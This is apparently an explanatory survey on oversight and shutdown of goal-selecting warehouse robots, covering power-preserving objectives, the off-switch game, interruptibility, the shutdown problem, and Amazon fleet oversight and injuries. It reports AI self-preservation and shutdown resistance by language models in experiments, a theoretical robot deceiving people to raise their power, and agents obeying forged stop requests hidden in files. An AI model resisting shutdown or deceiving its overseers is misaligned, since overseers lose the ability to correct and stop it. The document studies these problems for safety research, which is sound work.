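A picker who can reliably send a tote to either of two stations has *X* = 1 + 1 = 2, so her power is 1 bit. If she instead has two conveyor belts, each of which sends the tote at random to one of two different stations, she can reach any of the four stations with probability ½ by choosing the right belt. Then *X* = 4 × ¼ = 1, and her power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives the robot a reason to make people's choices reliable as well as numerous.

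To combine several people's power, the robot uses a score that falls sharply when anyone has very little. Leaving out one further adjustment for changes over time, the score is:

−(1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + …)

Suppose a picker and a cleaner each have two options. The score is −(½ + ½) = −1. If the robot took away one of the cleaner's options and raised the picker's total to a hundred, the score would be −(1 + 1/100) = −1.01, which is worse. No number of extra options for the picker could make up for leaving the cleaner with only one.

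Heitzig and Potham also have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. They do this partly because their measure of power might leave out something important, which full maximization could then drive to a very bad level, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

In a small grid-world test of the objective, a locked door separated a simulated person from her destination. The robot didn't know where she wanted to go, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without an assigned task, at least with one person in a small grid.

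Their mathematical analysis of other simple situations suggests that such a robot would follow instructions. It would gain by committing in advance to how it would respond to certain words or buttons, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do. It would also ask for confirmation before acting, and would ask twice if the person was fairly patient and gave the wrong order 10 per cent of the time.

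### Vague purposes

The manager's instruction to keep aisle 12 productive is much vaguer than a request about blue cubes. Under the purpose framework, the robot has to turn the instruction into a mission, and a language model will produce some interpretation whether or not it matches what the manager meant. She could correct it with examples, but she would have to judge enough of them to cover cases such as an aisle with full shelves and tidy floors where pickers can't find anything.

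A robot that preserves people's power can't misread its principal's purpose, because it doesn't try to infer it. But it also has little reason to make a shop aisle productive. It might keep the walkways clear and the shelves within reach, since both give people more options, without favouring the goods that sell.

The same vagueness affects the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham's basic formula counts all goals equally, so its results depend on how finely the designer describes the world. If she lists a thousand positions for a tote and only ten places where a picker might want to stand, the robot will give far more weight to moving totes than to letting people move around.

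### Conflicting users

When the robot moves the fast-selling goods to the entrance, the manager gains and the pickers lose. The purpose framework can represent both sides as missions with separate weights and let the weights change with the user or the setting, but it doesn't specify who may set them. If the manager's mission has a weight of 3 and the pickers' has 2, the robot will favour the manager whenever the stakes are equal, and the pickers may not know the weights exist.

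Heitzig and Potham give the robot an objective that will usually lead it to split resources equally between two people, unless extra resources increase a person's power at a sharply rising rate. The objective counts everybody's power in the same way, so the cleaner gets some protection even though she is not one of the robot's principals. The warehouse company might object that it bought the robot to serve its own purposes, and that a visiting lorry driver should not have as large a claim on it as the shift manager.

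A robot that considers bystanders can also be less useful to its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses an older measure called empowerment, roughly how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. It examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of the two, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. Heitzig and Potham's score protects the person with the least power more strongly than a simple sum does, so it might help bystanders more often and leave users worse off. Their experiment included only one person, so it could not test this.

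A designer could combine the two approaches by making concern for people's power a built-in need and letting users supply the missions. Someone would then have to decide whether this need always takes priority over the missions or is weighed against them.

### Motives acquired as means

A robot may also acquire motives that nobody gave it, because they help it satisfy the ones it has. Baldassarre and colleagues deliberately allow this by letting their robot create new missions, with new utility functions, to support its existing needs and missions. For instance, a household robot might learn to open doors because it has to reach people in other rooms.

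Such missions can outlast their usefulness. Suppose a robot with a mission to refill shelves creates a second mission to keep bay 3 empty, because boxes there slow it down. Staff later start using bay 3 for returned goods. If the second mission has its own utility, the robot may keep clearing the bay even after the manager cancels the refilling. The rule for inheriting utility doesn't help, because it applies to missions that match a human purpose, and keeping bay 3 empty doesn't match one. The designer would have to make the value of the second mission depend on the first, so that both end together.

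Heitzig and Potham's objective discourages a robot from taking power away from people, but the robot may still gain power for itself. Heitzig and Potham imagine it opening a series of boxes full of switches that control different parts of the world. Suppose every box holds ten switches, and people can read the labels on only four. The robot hands over those four and moves on to the next box, because handing over switches that people can't use would only delay it. After ten boxes, people control 40 switches and the robot controls 60.

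The robot might also mislead people to increase their power. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or act selfishly, and each does best by doing the opposite of what she expects from the other. If they predict each other correctly, one is certain to achieve her goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly expects the other to be selfish, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. The scores are −(1 + 9) = −10 with correct beliefs and about −3.6 with false ones, so a robot able to influence their beliefs would choose to deceive them both. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour, though they are unsure whether effects that increase people's overall power should count as undesirable.

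The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to protect itself, since it can't help anyone once it is destroyed. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it. If people could do very little without the robot, it would disable both. In one calculation, which assumes a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone presses either button, this happens when people's *X* without the robot is about a hundredth of their *X* with its help.

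## Correcting and stopping a robot

A robot that only delivers totes can have the same reason to disable its stop button as one built to increase people's power, and neither needs a survival instinct. Suppose the delivery robot's software picks whichever action it predicts will deliver the most totes. The robot will deliver ten by the end of the shift if people leave it running, but only six if they stop it now. An action that makes a stop less likely therefore scores higher, just as keeping the present goal scored higher than replacing it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

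This reasoning applies only to a machine that can predict being stopped and influence whether it happens. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts such machines with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that has no information that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so. The same is largely true of a frozen policy that only moves totes. A planner built on a foundation model is different because the model's training text includes a great deal about people switching machines off.

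Even a robot that plans ahead need not resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that resistance is likely because, in some new situations, most of the reward functions that fit an agent's training favour staying on. Thorstad objects that this treats all of those functions as equally likely, as though an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes might just as easily steal an albino one as leave it alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is that an agent's behaviour under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it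 has.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked which objective would give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, the robot's objective is to maximize a human's utility, but it doesn't know *U*, the value to her of an action it is considering. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

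Suppose the robot in aisle 12 is considering moving the fast-selling goods to the entrance. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the move is worth +10 to the manager and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. The manager knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the move is good (0.6) | If the move is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
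| Defer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, even though the robot thinks the move is probably good, because the manager will block it only if it is bad. In general, if π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, the advantage of deferring is:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits because it learns about *U* from the human's decision. If a random event such as a lightning strike triggered the switch, the robot would learn nothing about *U* and would gain nothing by leaving the switch connected.

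People make mistakes, however. Let the manager err at rate *e*, whether the move is good or bad. She then allows a good move with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring yields:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Acting still yields 2, so it is better than deferring when *e* exceeds 0.4, which is also the robot's probability that the move is bad. With equal stakes, a robot that favours acting should defer only if it thinks it is more likely than the human to be wrong.

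This makes a confident robot hard to correct. Suppose the robot puts the chance of a bad move at 0.01 when the evidence supports 0.4, and the manager errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot will act because it thinks a bad move is less likely than an error by the manager, and it cannot tell from its own calculation that its estimate is wrong. The true expected value of acting is 2, compared with 5.5 for deferring.

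Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less able to pick a worthwhile action. The loss grew with the number of actions available, which is very large for a robot that selects its own goals.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child shut it off. But a robot that can discount a toddler's judgement can also discount a tired picker's, and may be wrong to do so.

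The game also covers only a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about *U* in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. As a robot learns more about its user, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. The game includes only one human. When a picker halts the robot because it is in her way, she reveals what she wants, which may not be what the manager wants.

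### Interruptions during learning

For a robot that is still learning, every stop is also training data. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner cares more about the outdoor job. The robot hasn't resisted being shut down, but its learning algorithm has treated the shutdowns as part of the task.

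Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible when, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to behave in the way that would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. In their model, an interruption signal makes the robot switch temporarily to a separate policy, which might stop all movement or make it step back from a cliff.

Whether the robot then learns the wrong lesson depends on the algorithm. Two classic ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the long-run reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action they move the estimate towards a target:

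Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest *Q* available in the next situation)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the *Q* of the action the robot takes next)

Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying on is worth 10 and going back in is worth 6, and people force it back half the time. Q-learning values being outside at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action even when people force a different one. Sarsa averages the two values to get 8. If staying indoors were worth 9, only the Sarsa robot would stay in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, instead of the forced one, is a small change that makes it safely interruptible.

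The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite environment in which the robot can get from any situation to any other, so it can't do permanent damage. They also require the robot to try every action in every situation infinitely often. To leave room for this exploration, the interruption signal must sometimes fail. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets a fraction *c*/log *t* of signals fail at step *t*, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, about 7 per cent of signals would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller *c* would reduce this, but no one would accept an emergency stop designed to fail some of the time. Many robots learn by policy search, which adjusts a policy directly without first estimating *Q*. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safe in this way.

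They also assume a correct reward for a given task, which leaves out a robot that chooses what to practise. Interruptions can distort such a robot's choice of goals. Fang and colleagues' robot arm practised tasks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* was its recent success rate. A task at which it succeeded 80 per cent of the time would have a weight of 0.2. If people then halted half of its attempts and the software recorded these as failures, *p* would fall to 0.4 and the weight would triple to 0.6. The robot would then favour the task that people kept stopping. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the record to correct for this is likely to introduce another bias.

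### The shutdown problem

An agent may learn nothing harmful from past interruptions and still try to influence one that it foresees. Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that meets three requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A robot fails the second requirement if it either guards the button or provokes people into pressing it. Thornley proves three theorems about why the requirements are hard to combine. When six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and cares about interference with the button only for its results.

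This theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one. Suppose a robot could deliver between 0 and 5 totes before either an early or a late shutdown, and always prefers more totes to fewer for a given shutdown time. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the robot is indifferent between 3 totes early and 3 totes late, it must prefer 4 late to 3 early. Each early outcome can therefore be matched by at most one late outcome, so the robot can be indifferent in at most 6 pairs and will prefer one shutdown time to the other in at least 30.

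The third theorem concerns patience. Thornley imagines an agent that gathers facts and would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. Under the theorem's conditions, it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, but patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result of training an agent to dislike interfering with the button, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers had thought of. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh a much larger reward.

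He has pursued another way around the second theorem, which assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent could instead have no ranking between outcomes with different shutdown times. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in simple grid worlds to collect coins efficiently within any given lifespan while choosing at random between lifespans. The training worked, but Thorstad thinks this approach sacrifices a lot of performance. If a short life offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 on average, while a conventional agent collects 100.

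Thorstad's main objection to Thornley is that nobody in the model has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request also carries information, as in the off-switch game, because people rarely shout "stop" for no reason. An agent with some concern for people's wishes would therefore behave differently after a request. Thornley argues only that agents may not always do what people want, which Thorstad thinks is far from showing that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

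That reply is more convincing for catastrophes, which are Thorstad's subject, than for warehouses. A warehouse picker who tells a robot to stop may only want it out of her way, and a robot that gave her wishes some weight could still give more weight to the delivery.

Neither side has a result for a learner that selects its own goals. Thornley's agent has finished training and its preferences are settled. A robot that generates goals may be unaffected by a ten o'clock shutdown while it practises a five-minute grasp, then choose a goal that takes all night, which the shutdown would interrupt. Its designers would have to show that whatever keeps the robot from interfering with its shutdown button under its current goals also works for goals it hasn't generated yet.

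### Shutdown experiments

Experimenters have mostly tested language models that do software tasks. Thorstad summarizes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction overrode all others lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

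Palisade Research, the group behind that work, also tested a language model controlling a robot dog. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the physical robot really behaved differently from the simulated one.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the results of the maths experiment had a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports a version run on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told the model to finish the problems and that it was about to be shut down, but not which took priority. It complied with the shutdown at once in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs, though the researchers counted even a brief look around as non-compliance. When they instructed it in advance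 to accept a shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. The figure rose to 100 per cent when the instruction also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, and it stayed at 100 per cent when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The model also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the problems.

The researchers concluded that the behaviour was closer to an accident than to a machine pursuing its own agenda. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and they noted that Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than theirs. A reader who commented on the post thought instead that the model did reason that a shutdown would obstruct its task, but that clear instructions outweighed this reasoning. The two readings agree on what the model did but differ over whether the tendency will strengthen as developers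 train models on longer tasks.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to newer models and ordinary work. They cut recordings of software agents at work at random points, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. The request might be a plain order, a notice that the task was cancelled, or a warning about costs. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

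Most models stopped nearly every time. Overall non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and some in which the request to stop was a forgery hidden in a file that the agent read. In those last tests, the right response was to keep working. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

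| Model | Disobeyed a genuine request, with check | Disobeyed a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

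When the models had no way to check who was asking, those readiest to stop were also the easiest to fool. A digital signature helps with this in software, but it doesn't help much with a robot working in an aisle. A robot should stop for a cleaner whose sleeve is caught in its gripper, even though he can't provide a signature.

In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task took priority or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

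Such explanations fit DeepMind's account better than they fit a survival drive, but they are weak evidence about motives. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its behaviour, and on the programming tasks about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Two other models, acting as judges, rated the Terminal-Bench transcripts as almost certainly tests, though they were less sure about the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that people had assigned, so their results don't cover goals an agent acquired in training or chose for itself.

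The robot's motive makes little difference to a person in its path. A robot that finishes its delivery before stopping can hit her whether it is protecting itself or trying to complete its task. The motive matters to the designer, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but may only hide a preference for self-protection.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot can cause physical harm, whereas a software agent that stops usually just leaves work unfinished. A walking robot stays upright by adjusting its motors many times a second, so if it loses power it may fall on the person who stopped it. An arm without brakes can drop what it is holding. A driverless car that halts in a traffic lane endangers the vehicles behind it, as operators have found in service.

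A stop therefore needs to bring the robot to a safe state, one in which it can remain without endangering anyone. This need not mean turning the power off. A wheeled tote carrier can stand still with its brakes on, but a humanoid might have to kneel first, and a car might have to reach the side of the road.

The off-switch game can include this by giving each stop a cost *c*. Suppose again that the manager makes no errors and stops the robot whenever the action is bad, which happens with probability 0.4. Deferring then yields:

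0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × *c* = 6 − 0.4*c*

Acting yields 2, so it is better than deferring once *c* exceeds 10, when stopping does more harm than the bad action. This assumes that the manager ignores the harm of stopping. If she took it into account, she would let a bad action go ahead whenever *c* was above 10, and deferring would be no worse than acting. But people often press a stop button without knowing what the machine will do next. If she also errs one time in ten, some of her stops are needless, and acting becomes better once *c* exceeds about 7.

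A robot that applied this reasoning correctly would sometimes be right to delay a stop, for instance until it had carried a heavy load off a staircase. A robot that overestimated *c*, the loss from stopping, would delay needlessly, and an observer could not tell the two robots apart. Designers do better to reduce the loss itself. If an abrupt halt loses 12 units of value and a controlled one loses 2, deferring to the person is worth 1.2 units with the first and 5.2 with the second. Keeping the robot slow, low and lightly loaded near people also reduces the loss.

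### Wired stops and obeyed stops

*Human Control* (2023) models the shutdown problem as a chain of events. The system first makes a decision that can influence the human. The human then gives an instruction or doesn't. Finally, the system decides whether to obey, which determines whether it shuts down.

A stop button wired outside the learned system removes the robot's decision about whether to comply. Suppose the button cuts power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes close when the power is lost. The robot then stops regardless of what its policy computes. The manager doesn't have to rely on the robot's uncertainty about her wishes, its preferences about shutdown or its reading of an instruction. A planner like Qwen might refuse a request to stop, but its refusal wouldn't affect the brakes.

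But such a circuit can't lower a load or wait for a gap in the traffic before it stops the robot, and somebody has to be within reach of the button. It also doesn't ensure that people will decide to press the button. If the warehouse takes twenty minutes to restart after every emergency stop, people will hesitate, even though no robot has tried to discourage them. *Human Control* counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too. A planner that kept running after its robot lost power could send the same job to another robot.

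A stop that the learned system must choose to obey can do more. The robot can respond to a shout from across the aisle, abandon one task and carry on with the others, or pick a sensible place to put the tote down. But it has to notice the request, interpret it correctly and give it priority. In the experiments, models sometimes misinterpreted the request or failed to give it priority.

Designers can combine a controlled stop with a power cut. On a stop signal, a simple program that never learns lowers the robot's arm, and after two seconds a circuit cuts the power whether or not the arm is down. Machine-safety standards already allow for such stops. This suits an arm on wheels, which is stable without power. A humanoid needs its balance controller in order to kneel, and a car needs to perceive the traffic in order to pull over. If those skills are learned, the safe stop depends on part of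 the system that people may be trying to stop. Keeping the balance or braking software separate from the planner helps prevent a bad choice of goal from disabling the safe stop as well.

Neither kind of stop changes what the robot will do when it starts again. The manager can halt the practice with padded envelopes at midnight, but if she restarts the robot with the same learning signal and record of progress, it will probably go back to the envelopes.

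## Oversight of robot fleets in warehouses

A manager can instruct, watch and stop a single robot, but a large warehouse has thousands, and nobody instructs them one by one. Managers set targets for the whole site, and central software turns customers' orders into jobs for particular robots. Anyone overseeing how goals are chosen therefore has to examine that software as well as the robots.

### Who decides what

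In June 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. Its Hercules robots carry shelving units to workers at fixed stations, and its Pegasus robots carry single parcels on a small conveyor belt. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) describes two of the company's robot arms: Robin, which lifts parcels out of jumbled piles with eight suction cups, and Cardinal, which packs parcels weighing up to 50 pounds into wheeled carts.

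*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, sets out how the mobile robots get their work. It represents the warehouse floor as a network of locations joined by permitted moves. A central coordinator issues each task, which is to pick up an object at one location and unload it at another. The software describes each robot by four things:

*s* = (*p*, *θ*, *g*, *ℓ*)

Here *p* is the robot's position, *θ* the direction it faces, *g* its goal location and *ℓ* whether it is carrying anything. The robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The coordinator supplies *g*, which plays the same role as the goal input of a goal-conditioned policy.

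| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| How much to ship, and how fast staff should work | Managers |
| Which robot does which job | Central coordinator |
| How traffic flows across the floor | Central fleet software |
| How to grip or place an item | The arm's own software |
| What to do about fallen goods, jams and breakdowns | People |

The mobile robots don't choose any of their goals. A robot such as Proteus has some executive autonomy because it uses sensors to move around people, and Cardinal has some because its software has to find a place for each parcel. But neither works out what needs doing from a standing instruction, the way the imaginary robot did on Tuesday. The coordinator, which turns a site's orders into thousands of separate goals, is the closest match to that robot.

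DeepFleet is a set of four learned models that predict how a fleet will move. The researchers tested them on seven days of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training, and had each model forecast the next 60 seconds. The best model's predicted positions were off by 8.7 metres on average, after allowing for differences in timing. It did better on congestion, which the researchers measured as the share of travel time lost to delays from other robots. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the share is 20 per cent. The best model's error was 3.4 per cent of the true share, so it might predict 20.7 per cent instead of 20.

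Amazon announced that DeepFleet would cut the robot fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The DeepFleet paper evaluates forecasts but doesn't test that claim. It lists rerouting and rescheduling robots as intended uses.

Humanoid robots have so far done less work, and only a narrow range of it. The logistics company GXO has used Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, Digit, at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024. According to KultureGeek's *Digit*, the robots there have moved more than 100,000 totes, and GXO plans to use them at two more American sites from early 2027. These figures come from Agility, which has not published how many robots the new sites will get. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a cloud platform that connects Digit to a warehouse's management software, so its jobs presumably come from a central system too.

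### How many robots one person can oversee

Amazon lists flow control specialists, robotic floor monitors and reliability maintenance engineers among the jobs its robots have created. Fortune (2019) described a worker who entered the robots' fenced area to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams. She wore a belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change route. This gave her some control over the robots but not much oversight, since she could hear them moving but couldn't always see where they were.

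Overseeing warehouse robots is a form of what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control. A computer runs the machine from moment to moment, using its sensors and motors, while a person plans the work, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result. The person is needed only now and then, so she can look after several machines.

Researchers call the number she can handle the fan-out. They estimate it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long she needs to put it right:

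fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

An operator can handle (30 + 2)/2 = 16 robots if each one runs unattended for 30 minutes and then needs her for 2. If a disruption cuts the unattended time to 4 minutes, she can handle only (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

A million robots in 300 sites is about 3,300 per site. For ten people on shift to look after them with two-minute interventions, each robot would have to run for about 11 hours between problems. Fang and colleagues' practising arm needed help far more often, about every 12 minutes, so one person could look after about seven arms if each visit took two minutes.

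The formula assumes that robots fail one at a time. With 16 robots, the supervisor has no spare time, and a robot must wait whenever two failures overlap. If the times between failures and the repair times are random, averaging 30 minutes and 2 minutes respectively, standard queueing theory predicts that about three of the 16 robots will be stopped at any moment. A stopped robot will wait more than five minutes on average before the supervisor gets to it.

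Failures in a warehouse aren't independent, because the robots share a floor, a network and a software version. If a network fault stops all 16 robots at once and one operator spends two minutes on each, the last robot waits half an hour for help to begin. The fleet loses 272 robot-minutes, compared with 32 if the failures had been spaced out so that no robot had to wait. A stopped robot may also block robots that are working properly.

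Average neglect time can hide periods when robots need attention much more often. If neglect time is 30 minutes for 99 hours and 4 minutes for one hour, the average is 29.7 minutes, and a manager who staffs for the average will still assign 16 robots to each person. During the bad hour, 13 of those 16 robots go unattended. The manager could keep extra people on call or make sure that robots can wait safely, which is harder to arrange for a driverless car that needs remote help.

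Fan-out also leaves out much of what oversight is for. Neglect time usually depends on whether the robot is still doing its task, so a robot that delivers every tote but leaves the empties in a walkway would seem to need no attention. If robots chose their own goals, the supervisor would also have to review those goals. If each review took three minutes, her interaction time would rise from two minutes to five, and her fan-out would fall from 16 robots to 7.

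### Injuries from contact and injuries from pace

Warehouses have mostly prevented robots from hitting people by keeping the two apart. Many of Amazon's mobile robots work in restricted areas, and in July 2026 Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont* reported that Agility's robot Digit still worked only where there were no people. Agility's next model is meant to work around people, and a separate safety controller will make it stop or sit down if someone comes too close. Agility's Damion Shelton told Begeek that such safety functions should stay outside the control of generative AI.

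Robots can also endanger people without touching them. In February 2019, a fire that started at a robot's charging unit destroyed the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Andover, England. In July 2021, another fire broke out at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, and the company said three robots had collided. The second fire is more relevant to fleets because preventing collisions is one of the main purposes of coordinating robots.

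Most research on injuries concerns how fast people have to work. When robots bring the shelves, workers no longer walk between picks and can repeat the same reach all day. In *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024) compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. Severe injuries, which make people miss work, were 40 per cent less common in the robotic warehouses, but non-severe injuries, such as strains that lead to lighter duties, were 77 per cent more common. They attribute at least part of this increase to the faster pace.

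Workers' online posts fit this explanation. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that staff at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but that some had to pick two to three times as many items as people at traditional sites. Nobody has verified the posts independently. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* adds that the study drew partly on records from 2016 to 2019 and doesn't prove that any particular robot caused an injury.

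If severe injuries fall by 40 per cent and other injuries rise by 77 per cent, the total falls only if severe injuries were originally more than about 1.9 times as common as the others. If there were originally four of each per 100 workers, the total would rise from 8 to about 9.5.

Other comparisons have produced different results. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to lost working time. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found the opposite for 2019. OnLabor cites the coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54 per cent above the rate at other sites. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the coalition counts an injury that puts someone on light duty as serious, while Burtch and colleagues count it as non-severe. All these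 comparisons are observational, and robotic sites may differ from other sites in size, age or the goods they handle.

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, published in December 2024 by the majority staff of a US Senate committee, describes two internal Amazon studies that looked at the pace of work. One, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, before the risk to her lower back increased. The other, Project Soteria, proposed measures that included a slower pace. According to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office, Amazon never enforced the limit and rejected the slower pace.

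Amazon disputes this. It told reporters that a second team had checked Soteria's methods and found its conclusions invalid. Washington state's workplace regulators had also linked speed with injuries, but a judge ruled for Amazon in 2024 in a case over four alleged safety violations, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations*. The regulators were appealing the ruling that December.

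Amazon also argued that injuries would have risen with productivity if its speed caused them. Its figures for 2025 instead show a recordable injury rate 43 per cent lower than six years earlier, and a lost-time rate 70 per cent lower. This is good evidence that its warehouses have become safer, but weaker evidence that pace does not cause injuries. The company says it has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety since 2019, and better equipment could have prevented more injuries than the extra speed caused. The figures also combine robotic and traditional sites. Injury rates may also still be high despite the fall. Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) puts Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 at nearly twice that of other warehouses.

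An emergency stop protects a worker from a robot's arm, but not from a pace of work that injures her back over several months. Every robot may be doing what the coordinator assigned, so the people who can prevent the injury are those who set the target or decide what the coordinator takes into account. The coordinator could, for example, count each picker's movements and delay the next shelf once she reached 194 in an hour, which is Elderwand's limit spread evenly over the shift. If the software counts only throughput, the health of her back is one of the attributes missing from its objective, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

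### Goals that nobody assigned

A fleet can produce results that aren't anyone's goal. The DeepFleet paper mentions congestion, deadlocks and waves of traffic, which arise when hundreds of robots with sensible destinations get in each other's way.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, mathematically study games in which several principals each hand over their decisions to their own agent, and the agents' choices affect each other. Their example of two driverless cars choosing between two roads applies equally well to two robots choosing between two warehouse aisles. The fast aisle is worth 6 to a robot and the slow one 2. If both choose the same aisle, each loses 3 in the fast aisle or 2 in the slow one.

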